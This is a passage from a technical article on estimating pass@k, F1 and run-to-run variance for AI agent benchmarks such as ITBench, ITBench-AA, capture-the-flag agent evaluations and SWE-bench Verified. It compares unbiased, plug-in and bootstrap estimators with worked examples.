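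The scoring software reports means, standard errors and pass@1, according to its documentation, itbench-hub's *ITBench Evaluations*. Its k setting is the number of entities to read from the top of a single list, not the number of trials. Neither the paper nor the documentation describes resampling trials. The paper uses the word "bootstrap" for the step that starts the agent's investigation.

Every recall score in the table is a whole multiple of 1/35, which suggests plain counting rather than resampling with replacement. With resampling, a scenario with one success in three trials would add about 0.70 to the total instead of 1, because three draws would miss that success about 30% of the time.

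The eight ReAct F1 scores are also whole multiples of 1/35, but none of the EoG F1 scores are. Gemini 3 Flash with ReAct is credited with 33 scenarios under pass@3 recall but only 31 under pass@3 F1. If the calculation had averaged F1, the other two scenarios would have added partial credit, because any trial that finds a cause has an F1 above zero. The ReAct rows seem to count scenarios whose F1 reached some threshold, while the EoG rows seem to average partial scores.

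If that is right, the F1 comparison slightly favours EoG. As long as recall is nearly always 0 or 1, an averaged F1 can't exceed the recall reported next to it, so averaging would raise the ReAct scores by at most 5.7 points. The recall columns don't have this problem and show nearly the same gains.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, avoid the ambiguity. Each of their agents names one faulty service, and pass@k depends only on whether that service is among the true causes. They report F1 separately, to measure how well a run traced the path by which the fault spread.

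### Estimating the best of k graded scores

If pass@k F1 means the best F1 in k trials, the best-of-k method for continuous rewards also estimates it. The method weights each observed F1 score by counting the groups of k trials in which that score is the highest.

Sort the n scores upward as s(1), s(2), …, s(n). The score s(i) is the highest in a group when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it. There are C(i − 1, k − 1) such groups among the C(n, k) in total, so

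estimate = sum over i from k to n of [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × s(i).

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, proved that this estimator is unbiased. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) has a short derivation of the same formula. The argument is the same as for passes and failures, and the formula reduces to HumanEval's if every score is 0 or 1. Walder and Karkhanis also proved that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, so three recorded trials can't give an unbiased pass@10.

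Drawing k scores with replacement gives different weights. All k draws fall among the lowest i scores with probability (i/n)^k. Subtracting the probability that they all fall among the lowest i − 1 gives the probability that s(i) is the highest score drawn, (i/n)^k − ((i − 1)/n)^k. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) identifies this probability as the value that a bootstrap approaches as the number of resamples grows, so an evaluator can calculate it without resampling.

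Suppose five trials of one scenario have F1 scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 1, and k is 3.

| Sorted F1 score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without replacement | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weight with replacement | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.152 | 0.296 | 0.488 |

The estimate is 0.85 when sampling without replacement and 0.76 with replacement, while the mean of the five scores is 0.43. The second figure is lower because a draw can repeat a weak trial and miss the best one. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) proved that the with-replacement estimator is biased downward.

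Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, recommended the biased estimator, which draws with replacement, for estimating the best result of several rounds of tuning a model. In their simulation, it had the smaller mean squared error despite its bias, because its results varied less. It also led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two text classifiers was better.

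Their advice suits a single maximum better than a benchmark average, because averaging over many scenarios shrinks the random error but leaves the bias. For example, when pass-or-fail scenarios have p = 0.2, five trials each and k = 3, the typical error (root mean squared error) for one scenario is 0.36 without replacement and 0.33 with replacement. For the average of 35 such scenarios, it is 0.06 without replacement and 0.09 with replacement.

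Both formulas assume that the scores are correct. When a language model is the judge, the highest of k scores may belong to a report that it overrated. If three reports all deserve an F1 of 0.6 and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score averages about 0.68. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) describes a remedy for noisy scores. An evaluator with three gradings of each report picks the winner by two of them and scores it with the third, then repeats this until each grading has been the one that scores. The grading that scores the winner played no part in choosing it, so errors in the other two don't raise the score.

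### Three ways to get an F1 from several lists

Besides taking the best F1 from a single trial, an evaluator could combine the highest precision and the highest recall from any of the trials, or merge the trials' lists of entities and score the result. These methods can give very different scores. Suppose an outage has three causes and the agent makes two trials. In the first, it names only one entity, a true cause, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5. In the second, it names ten entities, including all three causes, for a precision of 0.3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46.

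- The best F1 in one trial is 0.5.
- The best precision and the best recall are both 1, and an F1 built from them is also 1.
- Merging the two lists gives the same ten entities as the longer one, so the F1 of the union is 0.46.

Computing pass@k precision and pass@k recall separately and then putting both into the F1 formula can give the agent a perfect score that none of its lists deserves, because the precision can come from one trial and the recall from another. Pass@k recall alone has a related weakness, since it favours whichever trial produced the longest list.

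A user could at least merge the lists. Suppose a system has 100 components, of which 20 are faulty. In each trial the agent reports a faulty component with probability 0.4 and a healthy one with probability 0.1, independently. After k trials, the merged list contains on average 20 × (1 − 0.6^k) faulty components and 80 × (1 − 0.9^k) healthy ones. The table shows precision, recall and F1 calculated from these averages.

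| Trials merged | Components listed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 37 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 51 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 72 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

As trials are added, the combined list's recall keeps rising, but its F1 peaks at three trials and by ten is slightly lower than with one. The first few trials add many faults that earlier ones missed. Later trials add mainly false alarms, because most of the faults are already on the list. With enough trials, the list would include every component and F1 would settle at 0.33. By contrast, the highest F1 among the k individual trials cannot fall as k grows.

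The extra trials are still useful if the user counts how often each component appears. Keeping only the components reported in at least three of the ten trials gives a recall of 0.83, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.79. This depends on the false alarms being independent. If the agent suspects the same healthy component every time, counting won't remove it.

### The cost of checking an answer

Jha and colleagues prefer majority@k to pass@k for root-cause diagnosis because testing a diagnosis means risking a repair. They accept pass@k as a measure of accuracy for code with good tests, but add that a coding agent with a low majority@k is still slower and less predictable. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on business software, leaves out pass@k because its authors don't expect users to retry a task repeatedly.

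A user who runs an agent three times gets the pass@3 score only if they always recognise a correct answer. If they pick a report at random, they can expect the mean score. For Kimi K2 with ReAct, pass@3 recall is 48.6% and mean recall is 28.6%. Majority@3 recall is also 28.6%, so trusting only a diagnosis that two trials agree on would do little better than picking at random.

Real selection falls between these extremes, because some checks don't require a repair. Kuvshinova and Jin's agent rejects a suspected cause if the evidence for it dates from after the first alert, or if it can't find the cited signal in the records. These checks only read data and can't confirm a diagnosis, but they can eliminate some wrong ones and close part of the gap between the mean and pass@3.

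Having the agent check its own answer is less promising. Sebin and colleagues found that incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure in all three models they studied. The agents tended to "declare victory" without confirming their answer.

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes, since one correct name is enough. Lu and colleagues cite results from another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, where agents identified a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5% of the time. The more often an agent tries, the more likely it is to name the right service for a wrong reason at least once.

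Pass@k is useful because it measures what an agent can achieve. If an agent finds the cause in one trial of three, it has the tools and knowledge to find it at least sometimes, and its developer can look for what goes wrong in the other two. Jha and colleagues' own experiments support this use, because they show that the ReAct agents were capable of more correct diagnoses than they usually gave. When the researchers rearranged the agents' investigations to begin with the path from symptom to cause, majority@k improved by 14–70%, although the agents received no new information.

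Milletarì and Kundu note that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k can justify training an agent with reinforcement learning, but they warn that pass@k does not predict or limit how well the agent will perform after training.

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter Google model, on mathematics problems, using the best of k attempts as the training target. Training for success in a single attempt gave a pass@1 of 22.2% and a pass@16 of 42.6%. Training for the best of eight attempts gave a lower pass@1, 20.7%, but a higher pass@16, 48.4%. Best-of-eight training would therefore suit someone who can check sixteen answers, while single-attempt training would suit someone who will act on one answer without checking it.

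### ITBench-AA: every cause, then precision

A newer version of the benchmark, ITBench-AA, scores partly correct lists more strictly. The testing company Artificial Analysis built it with IBM and launched it in May 2026 with 59 incident scenarios, 19 of them private. Each model makes three trials per scenario in the same harness, with a limit of 100 turns. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses a scoring rule called "average precision at full recall", under which a trial scores its precision if it finds every true cause and zero otherwise. The final score is the mean over all 177 trials, so a model gets no extra credit for its best attempt.

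This rule and F1 can rank the same two reports in opposite orders. For an outage with three causes:

| Report | Recall | Precision | F1 | ITBench-AA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes, nothing else | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All three causes and three innocent entities | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The two rules also differ in when an agent benefits from listing an uncertain cause. Suppose an agent is sure of two causes and suspects a third entity with probability q. Under F1, listing the suspect raises the expected score only if q is above 1/2. Under the ITBench-AA rule, the threshold is 1/4, because omitting a real cause reduces the score to zero. An agent tuned for one score may therefore list too few or too many entities under the other.

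Long lists of causes still lose points on ITBench-AA. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per scenario and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM observed that models that investigated too long tended to add symptoms, or the mechanism that had injected the fault, to their lists. Sebin and colleagues report that reliability engineers prefer recall to F1 for ITBench, where agents by design list no more than three to five entities. An engineer can look through five entities fairly quickly, but under the ITBench-AA rule a five-entity list with one true cause scores only 0.2.

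Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47%. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. These figures are far below the 94.3% pass@3 recall of Gemini 3 Flash with ReAct, but the two benchmarks use different scenarios and harnesses, and they score a list and combine three trials differently. With 177 trials, one perfect diagnosis adds 0.56 points, which is about the gap between first and second place.

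## Cybersecurity agents: resampling trials with replacement within each task

Jha and colleagues reported pass@3 for ITBench without intervals. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 95% intervals for pass@k, computed by resampling the trials of each task. The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string called the flag. A program compares the submitted string with the correct one, so every trial clearly passes or fails.

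The researchers used three benchmarks, with 36, 40 and 200 scenarios. They ran the agent 12 times on each scenario by default, and they computed pass@k for k from 1 to 10 with Chen and colleagues' unbiased formula.

### The procedure

The results form a table of zeros and ones, with one row per scenario and one column per trial. Wei and colleagues attribute variation in the benchmark score to differences between an agent's trials of the same scenario and to differences in difficulty between scenarios. They resampled only the trials, because the mix of difficulties was the same in all their experiments. Their intervals therefore describe how much the score would vary with new trials of the same scenarios.

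With n trials at each of M scenarios, the procedure is:

1. For each scenario, draw n results at random, with replacement, from its own n recorded results.
2. Count the successes among the drawn results and call the count c*.
3. Compute the scenario's score, 1 − C(n − c*, k) / C(n, k).
4. Average the scores over the M scenarios and store the average.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are B stored averages.
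6. Take the standard deviation of the stored averages as the standard error, or their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

Wei and colleagues used n = 12 and B = 5,000. Their pseudocode returns both the variance and the full list of resampled scores, so step 6 could use either. The charts show the intervals as shaded bands, without printed limits.

If a scenario has 3 successes in 12 trials, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 0.84. One resample might contain only one success and score 0.42. Another might contain five, because some were drawn more than once, and score 0.97. Scenarios that the agent always or never solves get the same score in every resample, so they add nothing to the width of the band.

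The width of the bands for the 36-scenario benchmark can be estimated roughly from figures in an appendix. A single run left 15.08 scenarios unsolved on average, and two runs together left 11.51. Dividing the difference, 3.57, by 36 gives an estimate of 0.099 for the average of p(1 − p). Dividing that by 12 trials and 36 scenarios and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.015 for the mean accuracy of 0.58, or an interval of about ±3 percentage points. Estimating accuracy on a wider population of puzzles would require resampling the scenarios too, which would make the standard error about four times as large.

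Wei and colleagues also tested an agent that rewrote its own instructions after each failure. Its attempts depend on one another, so the researchers did not use the subset formula. Instead, they treated each whole sequence of attempts as one trial, recorded whether it had succeeded by attempt k, resampled those records, and averaged them directly.

### Drawing k trials or drawing n trials

Evaluators use "bootstrapping pass@k" for two procedures, called here the n-draw and k-draw bootstraps. The n-draw bootstrap is the procedure above, in which each resample has as many trials as the original data and step 3 recomputes the estimate from them. In the k-draw bootstrap, each resample has only k trials per scenario, and the scenario scores 1 if any of them succeeded and 0 otherwise.

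The spread of the n-draw results estimates the uncertainty of a pass@k score based on n trials. The spread of the k-draw results estimates how much the outcome, success or failure, would vary if the agent ran k more times. The table shows both standard deviations for a scenario where a fifth of the trials succeeded and k is 3.

| Recorded trials n | Successes c | k-draw bootstrap | n-draw bootstrap |
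|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.365 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.174 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.500 | 0.054 |

Recording more trials leaves the k-draw figure at 0.500, because the result of a future three-trial experiment varies just as much however precisely the evaluator knows p. The n-draw figure shrinks, and equals the standard error given in the HumanEval section for p = 0.2. With 200 trials, using the k-draw figure as an error bar would make it about nine times too wide. The two procedures are the same only when k equals n.

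Both appear in Wei and colleagues' paper. To describe how the agent fails, they draw k of the recorded runs, list the scenarios that failed in all of them, and repeat this 5,000 times, as an appendix explains. The average number of unsolved scenarios falls from 15.08 for one run to 6.99 for ten, which corresponds to a pass@10 of 0.81. This strategy is "similar", as they write, to the one used for the intervals, but its spread would measure something different.

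It also draws whole runs, while the interval procedure draws trials separately within each scenario. The difference matters if something affects a whole run at once. For example, if the server was overloaded during every scenario's fourth trial, those trials may have failed together. Drawing separately within each scenario splits up those trials and makes the benchmark score look steadier than it is.

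Trinity-RFT, software for training language models by reinforcement learning, uses the k-draw bootstrap in its *Source code for trinity.utils.metrics*. For each scenario, the code draws k scores with replacement, takes the highest, repeats this 1,000 times and logs the average as "best@k". It also calculates the standard deviation of the 1,000 results but discards it, so it uses the bootstrap only for a point estimate.

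### Both procedures average to the plug-in estimate

For pass-or-fail results, the average of either bootstrap has a simple formula, and no simulation is necessary.

In the k-draw bootstrap, each draw picks a failure with probability 1 − c/n. The draws are independent, so all k are failures with probability (1 − c/n)^k. The average score is therefore

1 − (1 − c/n)^k.

In the n-draw bootstrap, the n drawn results behave like n independent trials of an agent whose success probability is c/n. The unbiased formula averages to 1 − (1 − q)^k for an agent with success probability q, so its average over the bootstrap draws is again 1 − (1 − c/n)^k.

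This is the plug-in estimate, calculated by taking the observed success rate as the true one. It differs from the unbiased estimate from the same trials. With n = 5, c = 1 and k = 3, the plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488, while the unbiased estimate is 0.6.

The plug-in value is lower because draws with replacement can repeat a trial. Three draws from five trials include only 2.44 different trials on average. The gap is larger when k is close to n. For example, ten draws from twelve trials include about seven different trials on average. For a scenario with one success in twelve trials, the estimates differ as follows.

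| k | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| 5 | 0.417 | 0.353 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.581 |

Wei and colleagues do not say whether they drew the k runs with replacement. If they did, their count of unsolved scenarios at k = 10 is too high on average.

Trinity-RFT's code does draw with replacement, for k up to n. If one of eight trials succeeds, the expected best@8 is 1 − (7/8)^8 = 0.656, which is too low because the best score in the eight trials is 1. The code also logs the average of the lowest score as "worst@k", which can be too high. If seven of eight trials succeed, the expected worst@8 is 0.344, although the lowest score in the eight trials is 0.

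Some users mistake this kind of calculation for the unbiased estimator. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the default pass@k calculation in verl, another training library, as the "bootstrapping low variance unbiased estimator" of Chen and colleagues. That estimator does not use a bootstrap. Trinity-RFT's function is marked as adapted from verl's. If verl's function also draws with replacement, its pass@k scores are plug-in estimates and tend to be too low.

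### Why the plug-in estimate is too low on average

For an agent with p = 0.2, the unbiased estimates of pass@3 from five trials average 0.488, which is the true value, while the plug-in estimates average 0.415. The plug-in estimate can look better when exactly one of the five trials succeeds, because it is then 0.488 and the unbiased estimate is 0.6. But the agent gets no successes in about a third of such experiments, and sometimes gets two or more, and the averages cover all these outcomes.

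For k > 1, the plug-in estimate 1 − (1 − q)^k is too low on average because its slope, k(1 − q)^(k − 1), decreases as the observed rate q rises. An observed rate that is too low therefore lowers the estimate more than an equally large error upward raises it. Suppose the true rate p is 0.3 and the observed rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, so it is right on average. For k = 3, the two plug-in estimates are 0.271 and 0.875, which average 0.573, while the true pass@3 is 0.657.

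The bias follows from Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For k above 1, (1 − q)^k is convex in q, so when 0 < p < 1, the average of (1 − c/n)^k is larger than (1 − p)^k. The plug-in estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is therefore lower on average than the true pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu use the same argument for pass^k, where the plug-in estimate (c/n)^k is too high on average. The simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also show the bias for pass@k.

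When n is large compared with k, the bias is close to

k(k − 1) × p(1 − p)^(k − 1) / (2n),

so doubling the number of trials roughly halves it. With p = 0.3 and k = 3, the plug-in estimate is too low by 0.138 for 3 trials, 0.036 for 12 and 0.015 for 30.

An evaluator can also introduce the bias twice by using the plug-in formula inside an n-draw bootstrap and reporting the average of the resamples. With one success in five trials and k = 3, this gives 0.415, while the unbiased estimate is 0.6.

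### Variance against bias

The plug-in estimate has an advantage when there are few trials. For example, with three trials, k = 3 and a success probability of p = 0.3 per trial, the true pass@3 is 1 − 0.7^3 = 0.657.

| Successes | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.343 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.441 | 1 | 0.704 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 1 | 0.963 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 1 | 1 |

The unbiased estimate averages 0.657 and has a variance of 0.225. The plug-in estimate has a lower average, 0.519, and a lower variance, 0.151, because it gives less than full credit to a scenario with one success.

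The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. It is 0.225 for the unbiased estimate and 0.151 + 0.138² = 0.170 for the plug-in estimate, so for a single scenario the plug-in estimate is typically closer to the true value.

This also corrects a remark in the *QuestA* paper, where Li and colleagues reject the plug-in formula because it has "excessive variance". In this example it has the smaller variance, and its real fault is bias. They were still right to prefer the other formula for a benchmark score, because averaging over scenarios shrinks only the variance. The biases of different scenarios are all downward, so they can't cancel out. For M scenarios like the one above, the typical errors (root mean squared errors) are:

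| Scenarios M | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| 36 | 0.079 | 0.152 |
| 200 | 0.034 | 0.140 |

The two estimates have almost equal error with four scenarios, and beyond that the unbiased one has less. With 200 scenarios, nearly all of the plug-in estimate's error is bias, so running a thousand more would hardly reduce it.

The standard error does not reveal any of this, because it measures how far an estimate varies around its own average, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. A smaller standard error therefore does not mean a more accurate estimate. With 200 scenarios, the plug-in score has a standard error of 0.027 and the unbiased score 0.034, yet the plug-in score is the worse estimate.

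A benchmark with many scenarios that the agent always or never solves would show less bias, because both formulas give the right answer for those scenarios. The bias comes from scenarios with intermediate success probabilities, particularly those that the agent solves once or twice in n trials. The plug-in estimate therefore lowers the score of an agent that solves many scenarios some of the time more than that of an agent that solves fewer scenarios every time, which can change their ranking.

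### Intervals that are too low and too narrow

The bias also matters when someone reports the unbiased score and uses the n-draw bootstrap only for its interval. The resampled scores centre on the plug-in value, so their percentile interval is too low relative to the reported score. In a benchmark of 36 scenarios with 12 trials each, every scenario with exactly one success lowers the centre of the pass@10 interval by 0.7 percentage points.

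The interval tends to be too narrow as well. For mean accuracy, resampling a scenario's n trials gives a variance of (c/n)(1 − c/n)/n, which on average is (n − 1)/n of the true value. This makes the standard error about 4% too small with 12 trials and about 18% too small with three. Correcting for this would raise the standard error computed earlier for the five-scenario table from 0.094 to 0.115.

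The shortfall can be larger for pass@k. For a benchmark of many scenarios with p = 0.3, three trials each and k = 3, the bootstrap's standard error is about two-thirds of the true one. Most of this shortfall comes from the third of scenarios with no successes, which contribute zero variance because every resample also contains only failures. With twelve trials per scenario, the shortfall drops to about 6% at k = 3, but it is still about a quarter at k = 10 and p = 0.1.

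Together, the two faults can make an interval miss the true value. In an artificial benchmark of 36 scenarios that all have p = 0.1, with 12 trials each, the true pass@10 is 0.651. The resampled scores average 0.517, and a typical 95% percentile interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.62, which excludes the true value. Wei and colleagues' benchmarks differ from this example because the agent solved over half of the 36 scenarios in a typical run. But their charts go up to k = 10 with n = 12, where both faults are largest.

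Centring the interval on the unbiased score and taking only the standard error from the resamples fixes its position. The width has an exact remedy if n is at least 2k. For one scenario, an unbiased estimate of the variance is

[C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]² − C(n − c, 2k) / C(n, 2k).

The first term is the square of the estimated chance that k trials all fail. On average, it equals (1 − p)^(2k) plus the variance of that estimate. The second term is the share of groups of 2k trials that consist entirely of failures. It averages (1 − p)^(2k), so subtracting it from the first term leaves the variance on average. Adding these differences over the scenarios and dividing by M² gives an estimate of the variance of the benchmark score. Li and colleagues recorded at least 2k trials per problem to reduce the variance, and this formula requires the same minimum. It still gives a variance of zero for a single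 scenario with no successes, so that case needs a different kind of interval.

### Drawing more trials than exist

Sampling with replacement puts no limit on k. An evaluator with five trials per scenario can draw 60 from them and report a "pass@60", whereas the unbiased formula only works up to k = 5. But 60 draws will almost certainly include a success if any of the five trials succeeded, and can't include one if none did. The resulting pass@60 is therefore almost exactly the share of scenarios with at least one success in five trials.

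Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, measured the error in such extrapolation. They had 104 sets of results from language models on mathematics and science questions, with 80 recorded trials per question. They took five trials per question, used the plug-in formula to predict pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60, and compared the predictions with unbiased estimates from all 80 trials. On the three groups of benchmarks, the average error was between 12.9 and 14.8 percentage points.

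They then fitted one smooth distribution of success probabilities to all the questions and computed the same scores from it. The errors fell to between 1.4 and 6.6 points. Such a model can do better because it doesn't count a question with no successes in five trials as impossible. It uses the results on the other questions to estimate how often such a question has a small but positive p. The improvement depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and the predictions remain imprecise. On one set of 30 competition problems with five trials each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

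The unbiased formula was more accurate than the fitted model in every comparison where n was at least k. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend the formula in those cases, and the model only when k is larger than n.

### What "stabilise" can mean

Evaluators often describe resampling as a way to stabilise pass@k. The word covers several different effects.

One use of resampling is to remove the dependence on which k trials were used. If an agent has one success in five trials, pass@3 computed from the first three alone is 1 if they include the success and 0 if they don't. Averaging over many random groups of three gives a result that doesn't depend on the order of the trials. This improvement comes from using all five trials, and the unbiased formula achieves it exactly by averaging over all ten groups of three drawn without replacement.

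Resampling with replacement can also smooth scores that would otherwise be 0 or 1. With three trials and k = 3, a scenario can score 0, 0.704, 0.963 or 1. The benchmark average then varies less between experiments, but it is biased downward. The smoother score reflects how many of the three trials succeeded, and reporting mean accuracy beside pass@3 gives the same information without bias.

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) distinguish two errors in a bootstrap estimate. Sampling error comes from recording a limited number of trials, and simulation error comes from drawing a limited number of resamples. More resamples reduce simulation error and an exact formula removes it, but neither changes sampling error.

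For one success in five trials and k = 3, the average of a k-draw bootstrap converges to 0.488, whereas the unbiased estimate is 0.6. The simulation error of the bootstrap average is 0.05 after 100 resamples, 0.016 after 1,000 and 0.0016 after 100,000. More resamples do not close the gap between the two estimates, nor do they reduce the unbiased estimate's standard error of 0.365, which comes from having only five trials.

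Trinity-RFT resets the random number generator to the same seed before every calculation, so identical data always produce an identical best@k. This doesn't make the figure more accurate, because the same simulation error recurs each time. Scenarios with the same number of trials also share the same draws, so their simulation errors may not cancel when their scores are averaged. Computing 1 − (1 − c/n)^k directly would remove the simulation error but not the bias, and the with-replacement weights from the ITBench example do the same for graded scores such as F1. Dodge and colleagues (2019) recommend such an exact calculation for the best of several tuning runs.

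Simulation is more useful for the ends of an interval, which have no such simple formula. If the resampled scores are roughly normal, each end of a 95% interval has a simulation error of about 12% of the standard error with 500 resamples and 4% with 5,000, so the 5,000 that Wei and colleagues used are ample. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, reports that some of its intervals did not change when the number of resamples rose from 500 to 2,500, and concludes that 500 was already "stable". This is a good check on the simulation, but it doesn't show whether there were enough trials, because a benchmark with far too few could pass it too.

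*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples and notes that this number controls only the precision of the simulated percentiles. The sample size is still the number of test examples, so a test set of 45 examples gives a wide interval.

Jiang and colleagues use "stabilize" in yet another sense, to mean recording a number of trials n that is large relative to k. This does reduce the sampling error, because each additional trial is a new observation of the agent, whereas an additional resample only reuses existing observations.

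## SWE-bench and BC-Bench: how much results vary between runs

Wei and colleagues used resampling to estimate how much a score would change if the agent repeated the benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this change directly by running each coding agent ten times on the 500 GitHub issues of SWE-bench Verified.

They tested three models. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B trained further for agentic coding, and Devstral 2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two harnesses, a minimal one they wrote called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. They tested each combination at the model's usual temperature and at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 trials. The table gives the mean score over ten runs in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

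| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral 2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

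The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the configuration. This range would widen with more runs. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the expected range is 1.7 points for two runs, 4.6 for ten and 7.5 for a hundred. The standard deviation does not tend to grow with the number of runs, so it is the better figure to compare between studies.

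Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation was the same in two of the six pairs and higher in the other four, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so the increases may be chance. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

Runs at temperature zero stayed identical for longer but still diverged early. In nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview, from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B and from 115 to 212 for Devstral 2, all within the first 1% of the transcript. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens matched, then one run continued with "search for" and the other with "check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place,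 while the second searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs to vary more on longer tasks, because early differences have more time to grow. But two runs can differ from the fifth token onward and still both succeed. The score varies only as much as the outcomes do, and that variation is limited because each run can only succeed or fail.

### The spread that independent trials predict

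The result of one trial, counted as 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p). If the trials are independent, their variances add up, so on a fixed benchmark the standard deviation of a single run's score is

√(sum of p(1 − p) over the scenarios) / M.

Test cases that an agent always or never solves add no variation between runs. In five runs of one agent on the coding benchmark *AgentLens* (2026), 15 of 32 test cases always passed and one always failed, so all the variation in the pass rate came from the other 16.

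An evaluator can estimate the sum by replacing p with c/n and multiplying each term by n/(n − 1) to remove the bias. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used this estimator on 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times.

Counting the scenarios whose result changed between two runs is enough to estimate a score's standard deviation. A scenario that passes with probability p changes with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the count estimates the sum of p(1 − p), which is the variance of the number passed. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* reports two runs of the model Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified, with scores of 70.6% and 72.8%. The result changed on 53 of the 500 issues, which gives each score a standard deviation of √26.5 / 500, or 1.0 percentage point. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5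 points, so a gap of 2.2 points is unremarkable.

For the ten-run experiment, the sum can be worked out from pass@5 and pass^5. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, and Devstral 2 in nano-agent had 76.2% and 49.1%. (The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. That figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.)

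The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the chance that five trials give mixed results, averaged over scenarios. For one scenario this chance is 1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5. Writing x for p(1 − p), it simplifies to 5x(1 − x). Since x is never more than 0.25, the average of p(1 − p) must lie between 1/5 and 4/15 of the gap. This is narrow enough for a useful comparison, in percentage points:

| Agent | Pass@5 minus pass^5 | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
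|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 37.4 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.5 |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 27.1 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.1 |

The predictions fit well, given that ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Chance on individual issues is enough to explain the spread, and there is no sign that anything, such as an overloaded server, disturbed whole runs.

A common shortcut is to use the overall mean m in the formula, which becomes √(m(1 − m)/M). For DeepSWE-preview this gives 2.1 points, which is too high because the shortcut assumes every issue is equally hard. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals calculated this way were typically about twice as wide as they should be for a fixed set of problems.

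The shortcut is still useful as an upper bound on how much independent trials with mean m can vary. On 500 scenarios, the bound is never above 2.2 points, regardless of transcript length. None of the twelve configurations exceeded its bound.

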